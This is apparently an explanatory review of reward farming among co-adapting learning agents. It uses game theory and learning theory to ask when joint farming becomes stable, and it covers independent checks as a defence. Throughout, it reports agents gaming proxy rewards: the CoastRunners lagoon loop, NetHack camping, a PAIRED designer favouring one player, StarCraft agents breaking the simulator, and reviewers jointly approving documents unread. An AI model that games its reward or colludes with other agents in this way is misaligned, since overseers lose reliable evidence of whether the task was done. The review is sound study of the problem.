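# Do Co-adapting Agents Break Up or Lock In Reward Farming?

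## Reward farming when other agents are learning too

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Designers often cannot reward the intended task itself, so they reward a measurement that usually goes along with it. Reward farming happens when an agent settles into collecting the measured reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each pass to hit three targets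 as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The game score is a *proxy reward*, the measured signal that designers use to train or select agents. It stands in for the *intended task*, which is what the designers want done, whether or not the proxy measures it. Reward farming is also called camping. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for agents in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Researchers had a good reason to reward the score, since agents win NetHack so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone.

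### When a proxy can mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong in this way. An agent's policy is its full rule for choosing actions. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy earns strictly more proxy reward but strictly less true reward than another policy.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values those results at 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the owner's ranking. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen scores nothing. The safe cases are fragile, though.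 Rewarding every room equally is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but not if the last room is worth 3, because the robot then prefers cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the last.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that safe proxies are rare. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, a pair of rewards avoids hackability only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. More useful safe proxies exist when the agent is limited to a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both theorems and adds a condition missing from the second. The condition excludes lists whose policies all fall on a single line when plotted by how often each takes every action in every state.

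Hackability means only that a reversal exists somewhere, and training may never reach it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the reversal to occur at the proxy's optimum, so that every policy with the highest proxy reward does worse on the true reward than some policy the proxy ranks lower. Reward farming also depends on the learning process, because the agent has to reach such a policy and stay there.

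### A second learner

The boat faced a game whose rules never changed. Once a second learning agent enters, the same action in the same situation can earn a different reward later, because the other agent has changed. This is called *non-stationarity*, or the moving target problem, a phrase recorded in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can therefore change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same.

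Co-adapting agents, which change their behaviour in response to one another, affect reward farming only where their behaviour changes how much reward the farming yields. If a second learning boat entered the CoastRunners lagoon and took more than a sixth of the first boat's points, the first boat would no longer outscore human players, and racing might start to earn more points than farming. If each boat had its own copy of the lagoon, the second boat's learning would not affect the first boat's score.

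Three terms from game theory help describe where such mutual adjustment can stop. An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most against whatever the others are doing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is paper, until the opponent adjusts. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent is already playing a best response to the others, so none can earn more by changing alone. Two players who each choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability are in a Nash equilibrium. In a *strict equilibrium*, any agent that changes alone earns strictly less, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. The rock-paper-scissors equilibrium is not strict, because a player who switches to always playing rock still breaks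 even on average.

Two ways of training agents together are common in this research. In *self-play*, an agent's partners or opponents are current or past copies of itself. The program TD-Gammon learned this way to play backgammon competitively with human experts. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that researchers also use the term more loosely, for any agents that share a learning algorithm. *Population training* develops many different agents together, often copying the better ones and replacing the worse ones. A poker program might, for instance, practise against a pool of cautious and reckless players. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys a method of this type, which repeatedly adds to its pool an agent that responds to a mixture of the existing ones. Training against a variety of agents can produce more robust strategies than self-play does.

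### What people expect to happen

One view is that adapting rivals keep removing easy rewards. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) begin with a player alone at a Go board who wants to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. When an opponent starts placing white stones, that plan stops working. They argue that one agent's improvement changes the best response for the others, so interaction produces a sequence of new problems that no designer has to write, which they call an autocurriculum. An agent inside it tries new behaviour because its old behaviour no longer works. This can move the agent out of a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves, where it would otherwise have stayed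 indefinitely.

The mechanism can work through crowding as well as direct opposition. Leibo and colleagues describe Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of agents grow in proportion to their success. As a successful group grows, more agents compete for the same limited resources, and the group's existing policy becomes less valuable. The researchers report that the method escapes poor local optima in which leading single-agent methods get stuck.

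They also set limits on the argument. In games like rock-paper-scissors, the challenges can cycle forever, and self-play agents that forget how to beat old opponents can cycle in the same way. In games with few strategies, they expect the process to approach a Nash equilibrium. In a shared fishery or pasture, where each user gains by taking a little more, no user can prevent collapse by holding back alone, so a critical fraction of the users must change their behavior.

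The argument is also difficult to apply to reward farming. An agent stuck in a poor local optimum gets less reward than it could, but the CoastRunners agent got more reward in the lagoon than it would have for finishing the race. An agent that got better at escaping inferior solutions would have reached the lagoon sooner. Rivals help only if their learning pushes the reward for farming below the reward for the intended task.

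Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, expects interaction between agents to cause additional failures. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Earlier work had mostly considered a single optimiser. Manheim lists five ways several optimisers can fail: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, feeding another agent false or filtered data, and taking direct control of another agent's reward or computer system.

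Accidental steering can happen without a hostile agent. In Manheim's model, a metric tracks the goal up to a threshold, beyond which further gains harm the goal. No agent can move the metric to the threshold alone, but together they can push it past. If the threshold is 10 and three agents can each add 4, any one or two of them are harmless, but all three together do damage. Fishing fleets in separate regions can cause a collapse in this way because each sees only its local stock.

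Coordination failure bears more directly on lock-in. Manheim draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of inadequate equilibria, bad states that are stable and hard to leave even when the agents share goals. In a brief aside, Manheim also says that a system can reinforce its own mistakes if it validates its metrics partly against its own outputs, and thinks systems trained by self-play are especially prone to this. The paper's toy models and collected cases show that such failures can occur, but not how often.

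Dharna and colleagues collected a case in which learning agents farmed reward in a way that none could have alone. The training method PAIRED uses one agent to design tasks for two players and rewards this designer for the gap between their scores, because a wide gap should indicate a task that is hard but solvable. When researchers tried PAIRED on robot control, the designer appeared to tell the players apart. It pushed harder against the player it was meant to challenge and made things easier for the other, whose reward also grew with the gap. The gap widened, and training did not work. The researchers never fully established how the designer distinguished the players.

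Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Joel Leibo, accept part of both expectations in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They agree that the more aggressively one system exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt and the regularity disappears. What replaces it depends on which equilibrium the agents reach next. Most coordination problems have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and they define cooperation as the process through which a society selects among them. Small differences in the timing or scale of a deployment may decide which *basin of attraction* the agents start in, meaning the set of starting points that lead to a given state. Leaving a bad state afterwards may be difficult or impossible.

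They also answer the objection that competition will produce cooperation by itself. They argue that this happens only under particular conditions, including repeated dealings between partners who can identify each other, some means of punishment, and selection that works before the damage accumulates. Deployed AI systems, they argue, often don't meet these conditions. The work is a position paper, and its opening scene, in which rival booking systems fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom reservations in 2027, is hypothetical. They give reasons to expect lock-in in some settings but don't establish how common those settings are.

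### Three outcomes that look alike

People who report that competition "broke" an exploit may have seen quite different things. In the most favourable case, farming disappears because the intended task comes to yield more proxy reward than any farm the agents can find. The first boat, for example, might go off to race if a second crowded it out of the lagoon. The proxy may be no better than before. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to the remaining agent, and a non-constant proxy is safe for it only if it ranks all of that agent's policies exactly as the true reward does. Rivals can make a farm yield less than the intended task without making the proxy meet this condition, and the farm may yield more again when the rivals change.

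Farming can also change form when an outside fix closes one exploit. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points and shields, but some enemy units regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team of agents repeatedly let these units recover and then damaged them again, when it could have eliminated them. After a patch closed that loophole, the agents moved on to a new exploit that broke the simulator itself.

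Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured a learned capability that develops before sustained reward hacking appears. It combines assessing whether a task is done correctly, predicting whether the proxy will accept the result, and reasoning about exploitable gaps between the two. When the evaluator changed, the capability shifted to whichever gap still earned reward. It also persisted when rewarding truly correct work suppressed the visible hacking. No co-adapting agent caused the change in either example, so the examples show that farming can move, but not how often rivals move it.

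Farming can also persist because no agent gains by stopping alone. Suppose two automated reviewers check the same 100 documents, ten of which are faulty, and each earns a point whenever their verdicts match. This is an *agreement reward*, a proxy reward given for matching other agents' answers. If both approve everything unread, each earns 100 points. If one starts rejecting the faulty documents while the other still approves everything, it earns only 90. Approving everything is therefore a *joint farming equilibrium*, in which both agents farm the proxy and neither can earn more of it by changing alone. The equilibrium is strict because a reviewer loses points if it alone changes any verdict. Populations that evolve or imitate can get stuck in a similar way if approving everything is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that once it is common, it does better than any rare alternative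 that enters the population.

Two reviewers that both caught all ten faults would also earn 100 each. The proxy reward is the same in both cases, and both are strict equilibria. An equilibrium means only that no agent could earn more by changing alone, whether or not the agents are doing the intended task. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the pool-growing method described above converges to a Nash equilibrium if it computes every step exactly. Where the proxy permits joint farming, that equilibrium may be a joint farm. Instability isn't evidence of honest work either, since agents that never settle may be moving from one farm to the next.

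To tell the cases apart, we need an *independent check*, a test of the intended task whose result the agents can't change by agreeing with or adapting to each other. For the reviewers, this could be a set of documents whose faults someone else has already recorded.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which outcome to expect. Evolutionary game theory gives the payoff conditions for each outcome, and learning theory addresses whether agents learning by trial and error reach those states or leave them. Simulations and experiments with human subjects examine what happens when participants are rewarded for agreeing, as the reviewers are. Games such as hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag show how self-play and population training affect exploits, and more recent experiments have language models train against, copy or review one another. Field evidence comes from markets, scientific publishing and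 deployed AI agents, where many parties adapt at once and an independent check is often hard to get.

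## Game theory: when joint farming is stable

Evolutionary game theory can extend the example of two reviewers who approve everything unread to a large population. Biologists developed it to explain contests between animals, and it tracks how a population's behaviour changes over time. Suppose that each agent either works (does the intended task) or farms the proxy reward, and that agents meet in random pairs. Let x be the share of agents that farm, and let F and W be the average proxy rewards of farmers and workers at that share. Whether the population locks into farming depends on how the gap between F and W changes as x grows.

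### The replicator equation and the stability test

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, assumed that the users of each strategy multiply at a rate equal to their payoff. The share of farmers then grows at the rate F minus the population's average payoff, which is xF + (1 − x)W. That difference equals (1 − x)(F − W), so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(F − W).

This is the *replicator equation* for two strategies. Farming spreads while its payoff is higher than that of working and shrinks while its payoff is lower. With more than two strategies, the growth rate of each strategy's share is its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

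In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) also derive the equation from imitation, without births and deaths. Each agent occasionally compares itself with another agent picked at random and, if the other got a higher payoff, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The copying step in population training is broadly similar. Hofbauer and Sigmund also show that two strategies can lead to only three outcomes, unless their payoffs are always equal. Either strategy may take over depending on the starting mix, the two may settle into a stable mixture, or the same strategy may take over from any starting mix.

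John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, as a test that needs only the payoffs. In the version that Maynard Smith (1974) gave in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, a common strategy R is evolutionarily stable if every alternative M meets one of two conditions:

- M earns less against R than R earns against R.
- M earns the same against R as R does, but R earns more against M than M earns against M.

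A rare variant meets almost nobody but users of R, so its payoff against R usually determines whether it can spread. Meetings between two variants matter only when the variant and R earn the same payoff against R. Any strict equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy is evolutionarily stable by the first condition. Under the replicator equation, a population using an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it after a small disturbance.

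The guarantee covers only small disturbances. Hofbauer and Sigmund use the term *invasion barrier* for the share of the population a variant must exceed to spread. Maynard Smith noted that a game may have several evolutionarily stable strategies, each with its own basin of attraction.

### Farming that pays more when others farm

In a harder version of the reviewer example, half of the documents are faulty, and a reviewer who reads them judges about 89 percent correctly, with errors independent of its partner's. Two such reviewers agree on 80 percent of the documents. If each reviewer gets 1 point per match, each earns an average of 0.8 points per document. Two reviewers who approve everything always agree, so each earns 1 point. If one reviewer reads and the other approves everything, they agree about half the time, and each earns 0.5 points.

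Averaging over random partners gives

F = 0.5(1 − x) + 1x = 0.5 + 0.5x

W = 0.8(1 − x) + 0.5x = 0.8 − 0.3x.

The two payoffs are equal when the share of agents farming is x = 0.375. Above that share, farming has the higher payoff and spreads until everyone farms. Below it, working spreads until everyone works. Both end states are strict equilibria, because a lone worker among farmers gets 0.5 instead of 1, and a lone farmer among workers gets 0.5 instead of 0.8.

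Mutual adaptation therefore preserves whichever behaviour is already common enough. Farmers must start with more than 37.5 percent of the population to take over, while workers need more than 62.5 percent. If every starting share were equally likely, the population would end up farming in 62.5 percent of cases. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) similarly estimates how often each equilibrium results among programs that play games against one another, by running the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting mixtures. Real training rarely starts from a random mixture, though. Reviewers that first learned to do the task properly would start near x = 0, while untrained ones might find approving everything much easier to learn and start well above the 37.5 percent threshold.

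The average proxy reward does not warn the designer that farming is spreading. Both members of a pair receive the same reward, and Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in such games the replicator equation always moves the population towards a higher average payoff. Here the average is 0.8 when everyone works, falls to about 0.69 at the threshold, and rises to 1 when everyone farms. If a population went from 40 percent farming to 100 percent, the designer would see the average reward rise steadily to a level that honest reviewers could not reach.

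### Leaving alone and leaving together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, but a group may gain by changing together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) contrasts this with the *strong* Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959 and in which no group can change its behaviour in a way that makes every member strictly better off.

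They illustrate the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In their version, each player earns 0.2 if both defect. A player who switches to cooperating alone earns 0, but if both switch, they earn 0.6 each. Mutual defection is therefore stable against a switch by one player but not by both together. Mutual cooperation isn't stable either, because a player who defects alone would earn 1, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

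Joint farming is a strong equilibrium for the reviewers because it already earns them the maximum reward of 1, so no group can gain by switching together. If all of them switched from farming to working at once, their reward would fall to 0.8. A smaller group would do no better, even if its members met only each other. The reviewers' farm is therefore harder to escape than a bad equilibrium that everyone would leave if they could agree to do so at the same time.

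Honest work is stable against small groups of agents switching to farming, but not against all of them switching at once, because every agent would then earn more proxy reward. Better communication between the agents would therefore tend to hurt the designer, since it would help working agents switch to farming together and give farming agents no reason to stop.

This depends on joint farming having a higher payoff than joint work. If two farmers earned only 0.7 each, with the other payoffs unchanged, both states would still be strict equilibria, but farmers would each gain 0.1 if they all switched to working at once. If only half the population switched, workers would earn 0.65 and the remaining farmers 0.6, so working would continue to spread, but for a while everybody would earn less than the 0.7 they earned before. Those who switch would gain immediately only if they made up more than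 two thirds of the population.

### Farming that pays less when others farm

Some farms yield less reward per agent as more agents use them, as the CoastRunners lagoon would with a second boat. Suppose a farmer earns 1 when it meets a worker and 0.2 when it meets another farmer, while a worker always earns 0.5. If a share x of the population farms, farmers average F = 1 − 0.8x and workers average W = 0.5, which are equal at x = 0.625. Farming spreads below that share and shrinks above it, so a population that contains both kinds of agent settles at 62.5 percent farmers.

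The stability test confirms this. Let R be the mixed strategy of farming with probability 0.625. Every strategy earns 0.5 against R, so stability depends on the second condition. Against a variant that farms with some other probability y, R earns 0.8(0.625 − y)² more than the variant earns against itself. This difference is positive whenever y differs from 0.625, so R is evolutionarily stable.

At the mixture, farmers and workers both earn 0.5, so the average proxy reward is the same as if everyone worked. Crowding has removed the advantage of farming, yet most agents still farm and only 37.5 percent do the task. Maynard Smith found a similar result for contests in which the animal that displays longest wins. At the stable strategy, the average gain from a contest is zero because the animals lose as much by displaying as they gain from the prize. They would do better as a group if they kept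 all their contests short.

More generally, let a lone farmer earn *a*, a farmer among farmers earn *b*, and a worker earn *w*, with *a* greater than *w* and *w* greater than *b*. The stable share of farmers is (*a* − *w*)/(*a* − *b*). Heavier crowding lowers *b* and reduces this share. If two farmers who met each lost 1.5 points, for example, it would fall to 20 percent. It never reaches zero, because a farmer with no rivals nearby still earns *a*. Rivals can remove the farm completely only if they lower the first farmer's reward to the level of honest work. The hawk-dove game has the same structure. In the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a hawk can enter a population of doves because it earns 2 where they earn 1, and a dove can enter a population of hawks. The ratio of the prize to the cost of fighting sets the share of hawks that remains.

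Such a mixture forms only if the agents are interchangeable. Two learners often have separate identities and train only against each other. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the only stable resting points in this setting are strict equilibria. With the payoffs above, one agent always farms and earns 1, while the other always works and earns 0.5. The worker would get only 0.2 if it also farmed.

Even interchangeable agents can divide the roles if they share an arbitrary signal. Maynard Smith proved this for territorial contests, in which "the first to arrive stays and the other retreats" can be evolutionarily stable even though arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The opposite convention can also be stable. In either setting, an observer who watched only the working agent might conclude that competition had stopped it from farming, and miss that its partner was farming undisturbed.

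### Farming that pays the same whatever others do

If each boat instead has its own lagoon, farming always earns 1 and working always earns 0.5. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x), whose only stable resting point is x = 1, where every agent farms. Starting from 1 percent farmers, the population passes 50 percent after about 9 units of time and 99 percent after about 18. The outcome hardly depends on the exact equation, because Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a strategy that always earns less than another single strategy dies out under any imitation rule that makes strategies grow faster when they earn more. An agent learning alone would also end up farming, so co-adaptation does not explain the outcome.

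A recent paper with the word "equilibrium" in its title belongs with this case. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.
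- When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The first four are enough for the main result that the agent puts less effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses than the designer would choose, and overall quality falls. The designer gives each dimension a weight w, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, determines the agent's behavior. The agent then acts as if a covered dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one had weight (1 − λ)w. Relative to the designer's weights, the uncovered dimensions get the least weight, so a fixed budget of effort shifts away from them.

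For example, suppose there are two dimensions, both worth 1 to the designer, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The designer would split the effort evenly, but the agent spends 80 percent of it on the first dimension, which lowers total quality by about 5 percent. The agent still spends 20 percent of its effort on the second dimension, so this is milder than the reward farming in CoastRunners. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can also drop a dimension entirely, but only if the first bit of effort there has limited value.

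Wang and Huang credit the core idea to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort to the ones their employer can measure. They add the claim that the distortion grows without bound as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 quality dimensions and twenty create at least 210, so an evaluation budget that grows more slowly covers a shrinking share. They prove that coverage shrinks but assume that lower coverage always increases distortion, which their first result doesn't establish. In the square-root example, raising the number of dimensions from 2 to 100 while evaluating only one reduces the loss of quality from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, because most of the effort then goes to dimensions that are equally neglected.

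The "equilibrium" in the title is a single agent's best division of effort under a fixed evaluation system. The agent's payoff does not depend on what other agents do, and Wang and Huang leave settings with multiple agents or periods to future work. If the evaluation consisted of other agents' agreement, the weights r would change as those agents changed. The result would still describe how one agent responds at a given moment, but not whether the population then moves towards or away from farming. It supports the claim that incomplete evaluation distorts behaviour, but it is not evidence that co-adapting agents lock each other into farming.

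### How an independent check changes the payoffs

Suppose that the designer inspects some of the agents' output and deducts reward from those that haven't done the task. Let the deduction average d per meeting for a farmer and nothing for a worker. Inspecting one answer in ten and deducting 2 points for a failure, for instance, makes d = 0.2. Farming now earns F − d, with these results for a population that starts with both kinds of agent:

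| Type of farm | No check | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays more when others farm | Farming takes over if it starts above 37.5% | Farming takes over if it starts above 62.5% | Working takes over |
| Pays less when others farm | 62.5% farm | 37.5% farm | Working takes over |
| Pays the same whatever others do | Farming takes over | Farming takes over | Working takes over |

With these payoffs, any deduction above 0.5 ends farming in all three games, but the effect of a smaller deduction depends on the game. In the crowded farm, it reduces farming in proportion to its size. Where the farm pays the same for everyone, it has no visible effect below the threshold. Under the agreement reward, it makes a working population harder to invade but doesn't stop farming in a population that already farms, since farmers still earn 0.8 after the deduction and a lone worker earns 0.5.

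Under the agreement reward, once a strong check has pushed the share of farmers below 37.5 percent, the designer can stop checking and the population will keep moving towards honest work. In the other two games, farming returns as soon as the checks end if any farmers are left or new ones appear.

A designer who has an independent check may not need the agreement reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade one another's essays. If students are paid to agree, they can earn as much by all basing their grades on something they see at a glance, such as an essay's length, as by grading carefully. Gao and colleagues compared two schemes in which a teaching assistant grades a sample of the essays and students are paid for matching those grades. For the remaining essays, one scheme pays students for matching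 each other, and the other pays a fixed amount. They proved that, under a condition met by every applicable scheme they knew of, the fixed payment gives a stronger guarantee of honest grading and needs fewer checks.

The reviewer example shows why. Suppose the effort of reading a document is equivalent to losing 0.04 points, and a checked reviewer earns 1 point for a correct verdict. Reviewers who read are right 89 percent of the time, and those who approve everything are right 50 percent of the time. If reviewers still earn points for agreeing on unchecked documents, the designer has to check about 41 percent of documents before joint reading is as rewarding as joint approval, and about 61 percent before joint approval stops being an equilibrium. If reviewers instead earn a fixed amount for unchecked documents, checking a little over 10 percent makes reading the better choice for each reviewer,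 whatever the others do. With a fixed amount, one agent's reward no longer depends on another's behaviour, so agents gain nothing by coordinating. Other schemes keep the agreement reward and try to fix it by adjusting how it rewards matches.

This assumes the check stays independent. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into output that is hard to evaluate, but they say they haven't proved it. If that happened, d would shrink as the agents improved, and a check that once ended farming might no longer do so.

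### What the model leaves out

The model has only two strategies, while real agents have many. With three strategies, a population may have no evolutionarily stable strategy and may cycle indefinitely, as it did in a simulation Maynard Smith reported. The replicator equation also can't introduce a new strategy, because agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses. A farm that no agent has found would therefore never appear in the model, whereas agents that learn by trial and error sometimes try things no other agent is doing.

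The difference between leaving alone and leaving together is also more complicated when there are more than two strategies. Taylor and Jonker constructed a game with three strategies and a stable mixture that is not evolutionarily stable. A small group using a particular blend of two strategies does better on average than the rest of the population, but one half of the group earns much more than the other. Without sharing, the higher-earning half grows, which changes the blend, and the population spirals back to the original mixture. If the group shared its gains to preserve the blend, it might pull the population away from that mixture. With only two strategies, stability and evolutionary stability are equivalent, so this problem doesn't arise.

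The model also reduces each meeting to a single number, although over a long episode an agent can respond to what its partner has already done. In the animal contests that Maynard Smith and Price analysed, the stable strategy was to fight by harmless ritual and escalate only if the opponent did. A threat to retaliate can discourage defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would backfire under an agreement reward. If a reviewer reads carefully until its partner starts approving everything, and then does the same, their approvals match and the partner earns the reward.

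Finally, the model assumes that agents meet at random and know nothing about each other. Researchers can relax this assumption by treating a whole way of reasoning as one strategy. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* does so for programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) does so for agents built on the language model Kimi-K2. An experiment in the second paper began with equal numbers of three types of agent and let their shares evolve by the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, one type took over from almost any mixture, while in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma two different types could each produce a stable state. The 37.5 percent barrier around honest reviewing may offer little protection when agents can predict one another. It stops farming from spreading one reviewer at a time, but two reviewers who each expect the other to approve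 everything can switch together and raise their reward from 0.8 to 1 whenever they are paired.

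## Learning theory: whether learners reach or leave the equilibrium

The replicator equation describes a large population in which the share using each strategy changes smoothly. Many trained systems instead consist of a few agents that observe only their own noisy rewards and sometimes act at random. These agents may never reach an equilibrium that is stable in theory, because they may start in another equilibrium's basin of attraction. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if each agent adjusts without using the others' payoffs, no learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

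Constant change among the agents need not move them away from an equilibrium either. In the agreement game, two reviewers earn 1 each if both farm, 0.8 each if both work, and 0.5 each if one farms and the other works. A reviewer whose partner farms with probability p therefore gains 0.8p − 0.3 by farming instead of working. If the partner keeps changing but always farms between 60 and 100 percent of the time, this gain stays between 0.18 and 0.5, so farming remains the reviewer's best response even though its environment is non-stationary.

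### Strict equilibria hold learners in place

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, studied a widely used family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each agent keeps a running total of each action's estimated payoffs and gives higher probability to actions with higher totals. A penalty term, the regulariser, stops the agent from committing to one action too early. In one version, multiplicative weights, an action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total. With infinitely small steps, this version becomes the replicator equation.

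Suppose two reviewers in the agreement game learn by multiplicative weights, with a step size of 1 and no noise in their payoffs. If both start by farming half the time, each farms more than 99 percent of the time after 15 updates. If both start at 35 percent, just below the threshold of 37.5 percent, they end up working.

Giannou and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is stable and attracting under these rules if and only if it is strict. For any probability below 1, learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with at least that probability. The result applies to games with finitely many players and actions, whether agents see what every action would have earned or only their chosen action's payoff. It requires any systematic error in the payoff estimates to fade and the learning steps to shrink fast enough to limit the accumulated noise. Agents that see only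 their chosen action's payoff must also keep exploring, at a rate that gradually falls to zero.

The proof tracks a measure of the learners' distance from the equilibrium. Near a strict equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action earns more than any alternative, so the average update reduces this distance. Noise can increase it, but because the steps shrink, the total effect of the noise stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In that case, learners that start close enough stay near the equilibrium. If they stayed there without converging, the average updates would reduce the distance by an unlimited total and eventually make it negative, which is impossible.

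Mixed equilibria do not attract learners in this way. An agent in a mixed equilibrium uses at least two actions that earn the same on average, but feedback from a single round usually favours one of them and shifts the agent's probabilities. The mixed equilibrium in the crowded farm is therefore unstable for two separate learners under these rules too.

Joint farming and joint working are both strict equilibria of the agreement game, so the theorem implies that both are stable. It does not predict which one the learners will reach, or give a simple way to find the boundary between their basins (the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium). In a two-player coordination game called Battle of the Sexes, *Agentic Markets* (2025) compared the basin of one equilibrium with the region where the average update points towards it. Part of that region lay outside the basin, so learners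 can start by moving towards one equilibrium and finish at the other.

### The climbing game

An experiment by Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, shows how learners can settle on an inferior equilibrium even when they share the same reward. In their climbing game, two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

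| | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b | Second agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it towards the latest reward. Early on, both agents act almost at random. Against a partner that chooses at random, action a has the worst average payoff for the first agent, at −6.33, compared with −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Both agents therefore settle on c first, which earns them 5. The first agent then discovers that b earns 6 against a partner playing c, and switches to b. That lets the second agent raise the payoff to 7 by switching to b as well.

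They stop there. Both agents would prefer 11, but an agent that tries a alone gets −30. If its partner plays only a or b, a is the better choice only when the partner plays a more than about 47 percent of the time. Occasional exploration falls far short of this. If each agent chooses at random in 10 percent of rounds, an agent that tries a finds its partner also playing a about once in 30 attempts, and its average payoff from a is about −27.6.

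Claus and Boutilier argued that Q-learners in such games of common interest converge to some equilibrium, provided they try every action infinitely often while gradually exploring less. Leaving an equilibrium generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as exploration fades. Agents that could observe each other's actions performed much like agents that ignored each other. Knowing that a better outcome existed helped little as long as each agent still chose its best response to the other's past actions.

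In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) ran 500 trials of the climbing game with exploration settings tuned for the best results. Plain Q-learners found the payoff of 11 in 16 percent of trials. In a related game with a penalty of −100 for miscoordination, their success rate ranged from 0 to about 97 percent when only the exploration schedule changed.

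The early mistake is known as *relative overgeneralisation*. A learner prefers an action that does reasonably well with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. Matignon and colleagues describe the same problem through *shadowed equilibria*. An outcome shadows an equilibrium if an agent moving alone from the equilibrium can earn less than it could by any move alone from that outcome. Here the outcome worth 5 shadows both equilibria, because an agent that moves alone from either one can earn −30, while the worst such move from 5 earns 0. This explains why learners begin at 5. They stay at 7 because that equilibrium is strict.

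Some learning rules avoid the trap through optimism. In distributed Q-learning, an agent remembers the best reward each action has earned and ignores lower ones, assuming they came from its partner's mistakes. This method reached the payoff of 11 in every trial. When the payoff of 7 was replaced with an even chance of 14 or 0, the method's success rate fell to 7 percent, because the agents treated 14 as the action's true value.

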